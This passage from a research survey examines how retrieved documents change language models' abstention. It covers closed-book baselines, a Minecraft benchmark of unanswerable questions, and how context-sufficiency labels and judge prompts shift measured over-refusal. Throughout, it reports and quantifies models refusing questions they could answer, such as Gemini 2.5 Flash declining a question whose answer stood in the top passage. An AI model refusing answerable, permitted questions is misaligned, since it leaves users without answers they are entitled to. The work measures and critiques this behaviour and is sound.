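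Rayeed and colleagues also tested passages that are relevant and true but too general to settle the answer. One question asks which disease lovastatin treats, and the expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited form of high blood fats. The passage says only that the drug treats hyperlipidemia, the broader category. OLMo 2 7B declined to answer only 18.1% of such questions, compared with 43.3% for Granite 3.1 8B and 55.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, but more than half of the answers OLMo gave were wrong. A researcher who labels documents by topic would call these passages signal, count every refusal as an over-refusal, and rank OLMo the best of these three mid-sized models.

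## The same questions answered without retrieval

When a model refuses a question that came with useless documents, it might have refused without them too. Only a closed-book run, with the same questions and no documents, shows which refusals the documents caused. Results from this comparison seem to conflict, since documents made models refuse far more often in some tests and far less often in others.

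### Refusals of questions the model can answer

Zhou and colleagues based their experiment on how the model answered without retrieval. They used simple factual questions with short answers. For each question, they sampled 16 answers with some randomness and generated one more by always taking the most probable next word. They used these 17 answers to class the question as highly known, maybe known, weakly known or unknown to the model. They counted highly known and maybe known questions as "should answer" and the rest as "should refuse".

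The model then got each question again with ten passages. In the all-noise condition, all ten were hard negatives, close to the question in wording and meaning. In another condition, one of the ten supported the answer.

Without documents, Qwen2.5 7B refused only 2.7% of a set of Chinese questions. With ten noise passages it refused 36.3%. Its over-refusal rate rose from zero to 35.5%, and the precision of its answers fell from 41.1% to 16.8%. The published rates fit a set of 300 questions, 152 of them "should answer", and from them one can work out all six outcomes:

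| Label and condition | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should answer, closed-book | 119 | 0 | 33 |
| Should answer, ten noise passages | 22 | 54 | 76 |
| Should answer, one supporting passage and nine noise | 150 | 0 | 2 |
| Should refuse, closed-book | 1 | 8 | 139 |
| Should refuse, ten noise passages | 10 | 55 | 83 |
| Should refuse, one supporting passage and nine noise | 109 | 0 | 39 |

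With noise, the model refused 35.5% of the questions it should have answered and 37.2% of those it should have refused, so its refusals were almost unrelated to whether it could answer correctly. It refused 101 more questions than it had without retrieval but gave only 13 fewer wrong answers, because the noise also caused new mistakes on questions it had been getting right.

Some of this contrast comes from the labelling. A question counts as "should answer" if the model answered it well closed-book, so a closed-book over-refusal rate of zero is almost guaranteed. Selection also exaggerates the drop in correct answers, since a model tends to do somewhat worse on a second try at questions chosen because it did well on them. It tends to do somewhat better on questions chosen because it did poorly, which may be why it got slightly more of the "should refuse" questions right with noise than without.

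But selection can't explain 54 refusals. Prompt length can't explain them either, because replacing one noise passage with a supporting one removed every refusal.

### When documents reduce abstention

"Sufficient Context" reports the opposite for larger models from 2024, which abstained less often with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

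The figures seem to be for FreshQA, since a chart for that dataset shows the same 100% for Gemini. Because FreshQA's answers change over time, it is reasonable for a model with no documents to decline to answer.

The abstention rates with retrieval, however, probably cover only the 102 FreshQA questions whose contexts the automatic judge found insufficient. With retrieval, Claude answered about 64% of all the FreshQA questions correctly and GPT-4o about 79%, so they could not also have abstained on 52% and 31.2% of the whole set. The rates for Claude and Gemini also correspond to whole numbers of the 102 questions, 53 and 19.

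If so, the comparison is between closed-book results on all the questions and results with documents on a difficult subset. This doesn't weaken the finding. Claude's abstention rate with retrieval across all of FreshQA can't have been above about 36%, so the real drop was larger than the published one. The subset makes no difference for Gemini, because it declined every question closed-book, including those 102.

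On the 102 questions, Gemini gave 42 correct answers and, by subtraction, 41 wrong ones. Documents that didn't settle the question still helped it answer 42 questions correctly that it would otherwise have declined, but it also made almost as many errors. Not all such documents are noise, and some may have cleared up an ambiguity in the question.

Google's Gemma did much worse. Rashtchian and Juan report that it answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. They don't name the dataset, but it appears to be MuSiQue, because 66.1% corresponds to 183 of its 277 questions with insufficient context. No whole number of FreshQA's 102 such questions gives that percentage. The dataset can't be HotpotQA, because Gemma answered 37.9% of its insufficient-context questions correctly, which leaves at most 62.1% wrong.

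Here too, the first figure covers all the questions and the second only a subset. But Gemma's closed-book error rate of 10.2% on MuSiQue's 500 questions amounts to 51 wrong answers, so its closed-book error rate on the subset of 277 could be at most about 18%. The documents therefore raised the error rate on that subset by at least 48 percentage points.

Rashtchian and Juan suggest that extra context makes a model more confident. They may be right, but Gemma would produce the same numbers if it took an answer from whatever text it was given.

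Retrieval can affect the same model differently on different datasets. In the same study, adding retrieval lowered Mistral 7B's abstention rate from 29.8% to 11.8% on MuSiQue but raised it slightly on HotpotQA, from 7.6% to 9.2%. The model gave fewer wrong answers on both datasets, so a drop in abstention doesn't always mean more errors.

### Facts that neither the model nor the documents contain

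In all these tests, the model could already know some of the answers. Thakur and colleagues designed their Minecraft benchmark, DECLINECRAFT, to rule that out. Its search collection holds 2,642 wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. They drew 300 unanswerable questions from 170 pages created after that date, and 700 answerable questions from the older pages.

Every question opens with a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. The scenario makes the search more likely to return familiar pages that are related to the situation but lack the new fact. This makes abstaining harder. Removing the scenarios for ten models raised their average rate of correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4%.

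A recently released model might have read the new pages in training. To check, the researchers asked the 300 questions without supplying any documents and scored the answers against those pages. The best score was 19.8%, by OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Its training data ends in June 2024, before the new items existed, so it must have guessed from older rules of the game. The models with unknown training cut-offs scored no higher and showed no sign of having learned the new facts.

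The researchers tested 27 models. Thirteen of them can run with or without "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer), so there were 40 configurations. Each configuration answered the questions closed-book, then with five passages from a single search, and then with the option of up to two more rounds of searching. The table shows the average responses to the unanswerable questions.

| Response | Closed-book | One search | Up to three rounds |
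|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted not knowing | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denied that the thing exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answered anyway | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |

A single search significantly raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations and significantly lowered it in none. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions with retrieval (97.3%) than without it (90.6%), and their accuracy on those questions rose from 24.3% to 68.5%.

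This is much better than Qwen's almost random refusals in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, but the two tests measure different things. DECLINECRAFT's search rarely missed the right passage for an answerable question, so the models could usually tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones by reading the evidence. Qwen failed on questions it could answer from memory but for which it got only noise, and DECLINECRAFT's main test has no group of questions like that.

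The effect of search varied widely between models. With thinking off, Google's Gemma 4 31B abstained on 6.0% of the unanswerable questions closed-book and 83.3% with one search, and it still attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Qwen3-Next 80B's abstention rate rose only from 8.7% to 13.0%. The rate fell only for Qwen3 30B with thinking off, from 49.0% to 44.7%, which was not a significant change.

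Gemini 2.5 Flash, also without thinking, had the highest rate with one search, at 87.7%, but it declined 21.3% of the answerable questions. One of these was which mob (a creature in the game) would scare off a cave spider. The top passage stated that cave spiders are afraid of armadillos, but the model replied that the context didn't contain the answer.

Larger open models answered more accurately, but neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with how often it gave an "I don't know" response.

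### Premise denial and the lenient rule

The middle row of the table counts *premise denials*, which are responses stating that the thing in the question doesn't exist. One example is the reply that copper horse armor isn't a recognized item. Without retrieval, the average model gave almost twice as many premise denials as "I don't know" responses.

Thakur and colleagues don't count it as an abstention when a model says only that an item doesn't exist, because neither the model's memory nor its documents cover later additions to the game. The model should say that it can't find the item. The difference matters most when another program reads the response, because software may not notice the mistake as a player holding copper horse armor would.

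There is a case for being more lenient. A model that denies the item exists has at least noticed something unfamiliar, and may have avoided inventing a number. Thakur and colleagues therefore also report results under a rule that accepts denials as abstentions:

| | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 17.1% | 49.5% |
| One search | 56.4% | 70.2% |
| Up to three rounds | 46.4% | 63.9% |
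| Configurations significantly raised by one search | 38 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Configurations significantly lowered by more rounds | 30 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

A single search still helps under the lenient rule, although the average gain falls from 39 percentage points to 21. Two other findings do not hold. Under the strict rule, turning on thinking without retrieval lowered the average abstention rate by 14 points, with significant drops in 8 of the 13 models. Under the lenient rule, the average rose by 1.9 points. Thinking had changed an admission of ignorance into a denial 372 times and done the reverse 51 times.

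Newer models also do better under the lenient rule because they deny premises more often. With one search, Cohere's Command A admitted not knowing on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions, and the Qwen3.5 models did so on 35.1%. Counting premise denials as well raises the rates to 72.0% and 73.9%.

The strict rule is the better measure of whether a model recognizes a gap in its knowledge. The lenient rule doesn't even measure whether the model avoids making things up, because some of the denials it accepts go on to give a value or describe a different item. But the strict scores may be somewhat harsh, because the prompt never mentioned that the game might contain things newer than the model. Saying so might prevent many denials, but Thakur and colleagues haven't tested this.

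The strict rule is also harder to apply. The judge model matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 responses, but the annotators often disagreed with one another. Most of the disputed responses gave the abstention sentence specified in the prompt but then denied the premise.

### Why further searching undoes part of the gain

In the condition with more rounds, the model reads its first five passages, decides whether they are sufficient, and can write follow-up queries if they aren't. The extra rounds lowered correct abstention significantly in 30 configurations and raised it in none, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

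One question is about the archetypes of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. It has twelve. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B made up three. After one search, it correctly answered that the context didn't contain the answer. After more searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, an older creature, claimed the two were the same, and listed three sizes as its answer.

Part of the decline seems to come from the amount of text, since each added passage gives a model another chance to find something that resembles an answer. Eleven models averaged 56.8% with five passages from one search, 51.7% with ten, and 44.9% with repeated searching. In a separate run, eight models averaged 58.5% with one passage, 52.4% with five, and 49.9% with ten.

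The extra text may not be the whole explanation, because repeated searching also changes the queries and makes the model assess its own evidence. For that assessment, the model is prompted to decide whether the context is sufficient and what to search for next, but it isn't told that the collection might not contain an answer.

In the same experiment, most models become much more likely to answer that they don't know when given one passage instead of none, then gradually less likely as the number of passages increases.

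### Accuracy compared with the unaided model

Some comparisons with a closed-book run measure only whether answers are correct. *MuninAI*, by Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), describes Munin, a research assistant that a laboratory can run on its own computers to search its own papers. They asked 199 questions about scientific literature in three ways: with no documents, with five passages from a fixed search, and with Munin's full set of tools, which lets the model search repeatedly and read whole papers.

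All three models tested scored lower with the fixed search, which gave them five passages chosen in advance, than with no retrieval. With the tools, accuracy rose from 38.7% for the unaided model to 87.4%, so the documents had some use. Part of that gain came from outside the laboratory's collection, since internet access added 17 to 21 points.

Accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly, so an abstention lowers it as much as an error does. Fischer and colleagues report that with the fixed search, the models tended to answer rather than abstain when the passages were insufficient, so errors are more likely than abstentions to have caused the drop.

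When the source papers were removed for questions that Munin had answered correctly, it abstained on about nine in ten of those questions with Qwen models and about eight in ten with the smaller gpt-oss-20b. So repeated searching doesn't have to end in unsupported answers. Munin's reading tool can return an answer only with a supporting quotation, a safeguard that DECLINECRAFT's simpler loop lacks. Munin probably withheld some facts that the model knew, since the unaided model had answered more than a third of the questions correctly. That may be acceptable for a tool meant to cite a laboratory's papers.

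Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about ordinary retrieval. They gave 11 models 1,500 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA (a dataset whose answers draw on several sources). The models answered closed-book and with 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages in three different orders. One of their measures is the *no-degradation rate*:

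$$\mathrm{NDR}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q,k,o}\mathbf{1}\big[f(q,k,o)\ge f(q,0)\big]$$

Here *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) is 1 if the model answers question *q* correctly with *k* passages in order *o*, and 0 if it doesn't. *f*(*q*, 0) is its result without retrieval, and *Z* is the number of comparisons. The rate is the share of comparisons in which retrieval did not make the answer worse. Every model scored above 80% on this measure and on two others, which test whether adding passages or changing their order makes answers worse. GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%.

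These numbers are less reassuring than they look, because retrieval can only harm an answer that was correct without it. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly closed-book, its no-degradation rate is at least 1 − *a*, even if retrieval makes every one of those answers wrong. For example, a model that answers a fifth of the questions correctly closed-book will have a no-degradation rate of at least 80%.

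A model can lose most of its correct answers and still have a fairly high no-degradation rate. In the results from Zhou and colleagues, the Qwen model answered 120 of 300 questions correctly closed-book but only 32 with noise. It must have lost at least 88 correct answers, yet its no-degradation rate would be between 60% and 71%.

Cao and colleagues found that the larger Llama 3 70B was less robust than the 8B model. They attribute this to the baseline, since models with more knowledge have more correct answers to lose. They also had the models draft an answer from memory, then added the draft to the prompt with the documents. This made the models more robust but limited how much they gained from retrieval.

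Their results don't contradict the all-noise experiments, because ordinary search results often include the answer. The measure counts only correct answers, so a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer.

### Starting caution and missing knowledge

The table lists the abstention rates, ordered by how often the models abstained without retrieval. The row for nine models comes from Xie and colleagues' over-searching experiment.

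| Models and questions | What retrieval supplied | Closed-book | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Chinese factual questions | Ten noise passages | 2.7% | 36.3% |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | Ordinary search results | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| 40 configurations, unanswerable Minecraft questions | Five passages without the answer | 17.1% | 56.4% |
| Mistral 7B, MuSiQue | The dataset's 20 snippets | 29.8% | 11.8% |
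| GPT-4o, FreshQA | Web pages, apparently the insufficient ones | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Nine models, unanswerable questions | Search tool | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, FreshQA | Web pages, apparently the insufficient ones | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, FreshQA | Web pages, apparently the insufficient ones | 100% | 18.6% |

All the rates that began below 20% rose, and all those that began higher fell. This is partly arithmetic, because Gemini's rate could only fall and Qwen's could hardly do anything but rise. A claim such as "retrieval makes models overconfident" or "noise makes models refuse" therefore describes the closed-book behaviour of the models tested as much as the effect of the documents.

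Starting caution doesn't fully explain this, though, because several DECLINECRAFT configurations that were already cautious became more so. GPT-5 mini went from 43.0% to 70.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 56.7% to 77.7%. The passages may have made the missing information easier to detect. When asked about copper horse armor, Gemma 4 31B replied that its context listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions, a list that a closed-book model isn't given.

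The abstention rate alone isn't enough to judge whether a change in abstention is good or bad, because that also depends on which questions the model can answer from memory. The Minecraft facts were new to every model, so each additional refusal was an improvement by either standard for a correct refusal. Qwen could answer about half of its questions from memory, and more than half of its additional refusals were mistakes by the documents-plus-memory standard. When Gemini abstained less on FreshQA, correct and wrong answers replaced the abstentions in nearly equal numbers.

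### Matching the two prompts

A closed-book prompt can't be identical to a retrieval prompt, because it has no documents to refer to. If the two also differ in what they permit, the comparison measures the instruction along with the documents. Let *R*(*d*, *p*) be the refusal rate with documents *d* and prompt rules *p*, with *c* for the closed-book rules and *r* for the retrieval rules. The observed difference has two parts:

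$$R(\text{noise},r)-R(\text{none},c)=\underbrace{R(\text{noise},r)-R(\text{none},r)}_{\text{documents}}+\underbrace{R(\text{none},r)-R(\text{none},c)}_{\text{instruction}}$$

Separating the effect of the documents from that of the instructions takes a third run, which keeps the rules of the retrieval prompt but supplies no documents. This run is uninformative if the prompt tells the model to answer only from the context, because a model that follows that instruction must refuse every question when it has no context. The instruction alone could then account for the whole difference, as it could in Fasolino's control runs.

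A useful comparison therefore needs a retrieval prompt that lets the model answer from memory. For the question about the AC button, the prompts with and without retrieval should both let the model answer "all clear" if it knows, and both should give it the same way to decline.

DECLINECRAFT's closed-book and retrieval prompts both tell the model to refuse if it lacks the answer, and the retrieval prompt allows it to use its own knowledge. But the closed-book prompt requires the refusal "I do not know the answer", while the retrieval prompt requires "The provided context does not contain the answer". The model can check the second statement by reading five passages, without judging its own memory or deciding whether, for example, copper horse armor exists. The retrieval prompt is also ambiguous, because it calls for a refusal if the context "or your own knowledge" lacks the answer, which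 a model could read as an instruction to refuse whenever either one lacks it.

Some of the rise from 17.1% to 56.4% may therefore come from wording that makes refusal easier. Wording can't explain all of it, because the number of passages made a difference even under the same prompt. Using the same neutral refusal, such as "I don't know", in both conditions would show how much of the rise remains.

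A retrieval prompt with no documents in it isn't a neutral baseline either, because a model may interpret the gap as a failed search. Some models apparently did this with the empty lists in Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment.

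## How the labelling criterion changes the measured result

A model's abstention score can change even when its prompt, documents and responses stay the same. If a researcher relabels a context from insufficient to sufficient, a refusal that counted as correct becomes an over-refusal.

### One set of responses under two criteria

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions and refuses 40. It knows none of the answers from memory, so only the labels on the contexts matter. A researcher labels each context twice, first by whether it contains the answer string and then by whether its passages together contain enough information to answer the question.

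| Invented data | Contexts | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the string, sufficient | 40 | 2 |
| Contains the string, insufficient | 10 | 8 |
| Lacks the string, sufficient | 20 | 4 |
| Lacks the string, insufficient | 30 | 26 |

The second row would include a report that the Queen of Denmark had toured the Sydney Opera House. The third would include passages A, B and C, which establish where the architect was born without using the word "Denmark".

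String matching puts the first two rows in the "should answer" group, which gives an over-refusal rate of 10/50 (20%). Set-level sufficiency puts the first and third rows in that group instead, which lowers the over-refusal rate to 6/60 (10%) and raises the proper refusal rate from 30/50 (60%) to 34/40 (85%).

The better criterion, sufficiency, can also make a model look worse. A hypothetical second model, which tends to refuse unless the context states the answer explicitly, refuses 2, 2 and 14 of the contexts in the first three rows. Its over-refusal rate is 8% by string matching and 27% by sufficiency. The two criteria therefore rank the two models in opposite orders.

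### Half of the evidence

A similar change appears in real data when a search finds only some of the gold passages. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, each with two gold paragraphs. One of their search systems found both paragraphs for 15.1% of the questions, one for 47.2% and neither for 37.7%. Qwen3.5 9B abstained on 4.4% of the questions with both paragraphs, 37.3% of those with one and 81.2% of those with neither.

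The choice of label matters most for models whose abstention depends on the evidence they retrieve. Qwen abstained after 56.8% of failed searches when a search had to find both paragraphs to count as successful, and after 81.2% when finding one was enough. The looser criterion also raises its abstention rate after successful searches from 4.4% to about 29%. Apertus 8B almost never abstained, and its rate after failed searches rises only from 4.4% to 6.4% under the looser criterion.

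Neither definition is clearly right. When Qwen answered with one of the two paragraphs, it was correct 50.2% of the time, compared with 27.2% when it had neither. One paragraph may have been sufficient for some questions, while for others the model may have supplied the missing fact from memory, and gold marks can't distinguish these cases.

### Relabelling contexts without gold documents

A context may contain the answer even if it includes none of the question's gold documents. A common shortcut labels every such context insufficient. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) tested this shortcut in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* by measuring how often these contexts contain the answer in RECOR, a set of conversations in which each question depends on earlier ones. They used 858 questions from 211 conversations and kept the top five documents from each of four search systems.

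One user asks why glucose meters detect only glucose and not other sugars. A retrieved document explains that the meters rely on an enzyme that is very specific to glucose. The gold document contains the same passage word for word, but the retrieved one has a different identifier and an official label of "negative". Under the shortcut, refusing to answer therefore counts as correct, and giving the correct explanation counts as an error.

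Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) relabelled each context by content. Its input was the conversation, the reference answer and the five documents, and its output was "yes", "partial" or "no" for whether the documents supported the core of that answer. The table covers only contexts without a gold document and leaves out the "partial" verdicts. The ranking score, nDCG@10, is higher when a system places the gold documents nearer the top of its first ten results, and its maximum is 1. The counts in the last row are estimates from the published rates.

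| Search system | Ranking score | Judge finds the answer | Judge finds no answer | Shortcut correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, latest question only | 0.18 | 173 | 375 | 68% |
| Keyword search, whole conversation | 0.44 | 135 | 108 | 44% |
| Several rewritten queries combined | 0.55 | 133 | 30 | 18% |
| The same plus search by meaning | 0.59 | about 114 | about 13 | 10% |

With the best system, Phi-4 found the answer in 72% of the contexts that the shortcut labels insufficient, or about 90% excluding "partial" verdicts.

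Kochergin and Konovalov then checked whether a model could use these documents. Depending on the search system, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 62–67% of the questions for which Phi-4 had found the answer in the documents, and 23–30% of those for which it had not. Without any documents, Qwen3-4B answered 1% of the first group correctly. They ran this check for the first three search systems. Grading the answers with a second model gave nearly the same results.

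The 1% may understate how many questions Qwen could answer without documents, because it followed its instructions and abstained on 99% of them. The comparison with the 23–30% is fairer because the model had documents in both cases, although the questions differ and those in the second group may be harder. Even so, the gap of more than 30 points is hard to explain unless many of the supposedly useless contexts were useful.

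### Why stronger search systems suffer more

As the search improves, the number of mislabelled contexts falls slowly, from 173 to about 114, while the number that really lack an answer falls from 375 to about 13. When a weak system misses the gold document, it often returns nothing useful. A strong system usually finds the gold document, and tends to return something close to it when it doesn't. Most of the contexts still labelled as failures therefore do contain an answer.

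Part of this is arithmetic, since any imperfect test for a rare condition produces many false alarms. But the shortcut also becomes less informative in itself. One measure that doesn't depend on how common insufficient contexts are is

$$J=P(\text{no gold}\mid\text{insufficient})-P(\text{no gold}\mid\text{sufficient})$$

*J* equals 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. It fell from 0.52 for the weakest system to 0.15 for the strongest.

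With the third system, the answer in 41% of the mislabelled contexts came from a document that RECOR's builders had collected as a hard negative for the same question. In another 19% it came from the gold document of a different question, in 14% from a near-copy of a gold document, and in 13% from another part of the gold page. A dataset's builders label documents separately for each question, but conversations return to the same subject and web pages repeat each other's content.

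RECOR's hard negatives don't fully explain the problem. Kochergin and Konovalov repeated the test on MTRAG, a conversational benchmark that has no hard negatives and in which human annotators marked the relevant passages. The shortcut was right 72% of the time with the weakest search and 50% of the time with the two strongest.

Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Kochergin and Konovalov listed 258 comparisons that a study of abstention might report, such as whether one model refuses more than another. Replacing the shortcut with Phi-4's labels changed the sign or statistical significance of 75, including 13 that changed sign. Replacing Phi-4 with another judge, Qwen3-14B, changed the significance of 25 and the sign of none. Kochergin and Konovalov didn't correct for making so many comparisons, so these counts are only a rough guide to scale.

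One affected comparison is between how often a model refuses after a failed search and how often it refuses when given the gold documents for the same question. With the strongest search and the shortcut's labels, all three Qwen3 models appeared to refuse less often after a failed search. This strange result disappeared when Phi-4's labels were used.

### Whether the judges are too lenient

The judges may accept any document on the right topic, and better search systems may just return more of those. This concern is reasonable, since *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that lengthening poor passages without changing their meaning systematically raised the relevance labels that models gave them.

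Some mislabelled contexts can be identified without a judge because they contain a near-verbatim copy of a gold document. Such copies appeared in 1.6% of the no-gold contexts from the weakest search and 16.4% of those from the third system. These percentages are a lower bound on how often the shortcut is wrong, since contexts with such copies are only a small part of the mislabelled ones.

Kochergin and Konovalov also gave the judges documents retrieved for a different conversation on the same broad subject. Qwen3-14B accepted none of the 858 contexts and Phi-4 accepted 4.1%. With the strongest search, correcting for Phi-4's mistakes lowers the share of no-gold contexts that contain the answer by only two percentage points, from 72% to 70%. The test shows that the judges don't accept everything, but they could still be accepting too many documents about the same question.

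MTRAG offers a harder check because its annotators read and rejected some passages. Phi-4 accepted 8% of the rejected passages, compared with 59% of the gold passages. However, annotators never saw most of the disputed passages.

As a further check, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 250 contexts without access to the official labels or the name of the system that retrieved each context. Kochergin and Konovalov compared the judges using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two judges always agree.

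| Pair of judges | Yes, partial or no | Yes or no only |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Phi-4 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-14B and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

Excluding the "partial" verdicts makes agreement much higher, so much of the disagreement is about incomplete evidence. Four smaller judges agreed with Claude far less, with kappas of 0.18 to 0.25, and accepted 7–31% of the contexts taken from other conversations. Developers who want a cheap judge should therefore test it on such contexts first.

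The shortcut gets worse as search improves under all seven judges' labels, but how bad it gets depends on the judge. With the strongest system, the shortcut was right 21% of the time by Claude's and Qwen3-14B's labels, 10% by Phi-4's and 1% by those of the most lenient small judge. Every judge was also given the reference answer, which might bias them all towards finding support for it. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although its direction is well established.

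### Noise labelled as signal

Labels can also err in the other direction. In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined a benchmark about Mexican financial regulation. The benchmark had counted a question as "covered" if the search returned any text above a similarity threshold. AI agents checked whether the text contained every fact needed for the reference answer. Of 135 covered questions, 98 had all the facts, 13 had some, 22 had none and two were defective.

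Restricting the score to the 98 questions raised Qwen3.6 27B's accuracy from 85.9% to 100% on the same responses. The original scoring had counted correct reports that the text lacked the answer as errors, and had credited some answers from memory as if they came from the documents. Of the 55 comparisons between 11 models, 14 changed in statistical significance. In a separate test where models could abstain, Claude Fable 5 led a Claude Sonnet model by 11 points on the original set. That lead disappeared on the 98 questions because it had come from differences in abstention on questions with defective evidence.

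The perfect score deserves some caution because the agents could see two models' answers and whether a judge had marked them wrong, which might have made them more likely to blame the evidence for a model's failure. A program confirmed that every supporting quotation appeared in the text, but this kind of check cannot confirm that a fact is absent. The result also depends on the boundary between full and partial evidence. When Hu and colleagues added back the 13 questions with partial evidence, Llama 4 Maverick answered 104 of 111 correctly, significantly fewer than Qwen's 110.

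### Tests that give away their labels

A test with correct labels can still fail to measure whether a model recognizes missing evidence if something else about the context reveals the label.

The plainest case is a shared task built on MTRAG, in which every unanswerable item came with no reference passages. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes the winning system, which gave a fixed "I don't know" response in such cases and scored perfectly on the unanswerable items. That score isn't evidence of good judgement, because the rule required no reading. One of the team's models, working alone, abstained on only 54% of these items. The team points out that its system also did well on answerable items, so the shortcut doesn't explain the whole win.

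Unrelated documents often share few words with the question, which makes them easy to identify. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* tests scores such as word overlap by pairing a sufficient case with an insufficient one and recording how often the score is higher for the sufficient case. Guessing gets 0.5. On SQuAD 2.0, counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage scored 0.993 when the insufficient cases used unrelated questions, but only 0.573 when annotators had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage. The perfect abstention that Fasolino reports with off-topic passages may therefore show only that the model can recognize unrelated text.

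Removing evidence leaves traces too:

- **Number of passages.** On IIRC, a dataset where questions come with evidence sets of different sizes, choosing the larger set scored 0.891.
- **Word overlap.** When the researchers replaced a gold passage in HotpotQA with a random distractor, the distractor typically covered 4.6% of the question's words, weighted by rarity, against 44.8% for the original. Looking for the passage with the least overlap scored 0.941.
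- **Position.** If the distractor always takes the place of the missing passage, a model can learn where to look.

In the SciFact test that Qiu and colleagues rejected, a baseline that used only length scored 1.2 times as high as their trained verifier.

The benchmark in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* controls for these clues by making the two cases in a pair as alike as possible. When the researchers replaced a gold passage, they kept the number of passages the same and shuffled the order. For deletions, they used NeoQA, a set of invented news stories with evidence sets of 1 to 120 articles. Because the sets vary so much in size, size is a weak clue, and counting articles scores just 0.563. When they changed the question, they used a closely related one about the same passage.

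These controls don't remove every clue. Adding the same 20 passages to both sides of the HotpotQA pairs cut the overlap score from 0.941 to 0.510, but a simple classifier that was not given the question still reached 0.743. A further comparison used only pairs that matched on a particular clue. GPT-6 Luna, asked whether the context was sufficient, scored 0.764 on all the HotpotQA pairs and 0.709 on the 771 pairs with equal word overlap. Most of its success therefore doesn't depend on word overlap, though it is still far from perfect. Matching on one feature can also leave another that predicts the label. In 831 of the 832 NeoQA pairs with the same number of supporting articles, the sufficient side had fewer articles in total.

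A context can also remain sufficient to answer the question after a deletion. One question in FaithEval, a benchmark of altered contexts, is what teachers are at high risk for, and the sentence about burnout has been removed from its context. The remaining text still describes occupational stress as a hazard of the job. A model that answers "stress" has read the passage sensibly, but the benchmark counts that answer as an error.

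### Changing the criterion in the model's prompt

In all these comparisons, the researcher's label changed while the model's behaviour stayed the same. Few studies have directly tested whether a model judges the same documents differently when its prompt states a stricter or looser standard of evidence.

The clearest example comes from Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*. In their method, Llama 3.1 8B makes five suggestions about what information a context lacks, a program picks the most typical one, and GPT-4o checks whether that information is absent. If GPT-4o finds it, the context counts as sufficient. The default instruction let GPT-4o accept paraphrases and reasonable inferences, while the strict version required explicit matches. The rest of the method stayed the same.

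| Dataset | Inferences allowed | Explicit matches required |
|---|---|---|
| FaithEval | 57.6% | 90.2% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 69.5% | 84.1% |

The table shows accuracy against each dataset's labels. Jain and Garimella used the part of FaithEval in which every context is supposed to be insufficient, so accuracy there is the share of contexts the judge rejected. The stricter instruction therefore changed the verdict on about a third of them. This large effect doesn't show that the judge improved, since a judge that rejected every context would score 100%. With the stricter instruction, the judge's verdict on the question about teachers matched the benchmark's label, under which "stress" does not count as an answer.

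The rise on SQuAD 2.0 is better evidence that the judge could apply the criterion selectively, because that dataset also includes answerable questions. But Jain and Garimella don't report results for the strict version on their multi-hop datasets, where a ban on inference would probably cause the most errors. A judge that required explicit matches could reasonably reject passages A, B and C.

A model can apply different standards across runs of the same prompt. One context stated that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to a tour, and the question was how much the band earned from the tour. In one run the model labelled the context sufficient. In another, its output raised the objection that the figure might include other income. A researcher who ran each criterion only once could mistake this variation for an effect of the criterion's wording.

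Evidence from other tasks suggests that models do respond to a stated threshold. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models judged whether responses were safe, first under a strict rubric and then under a lenient one. Between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts changed, and at least 99% of the changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", as the lenient rubric implied.

The amount of detail in a prompt can also matter. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges' leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one, although their accuracy on the benchmark stayed similar. A stricter criterion usually takes more words to state, so a fair test would need prompts of equal length. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) offers a suitable design for grading responses. Its conservative and permissive versions each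 add one instruction about evidence to the same base prompt.

None of these experiments tests the model that writes the answer. Setiawan's three prompts come closest, but they varied whether the model was allowed to abstain and whether it should analyse its context first, not how much evidence it needed before answering. A direct test would give an answering model passages A and B, tell it in one run to accept ordinary inferences and in another to require that the passages state every step, and count how often it answers "Denmark" in each.

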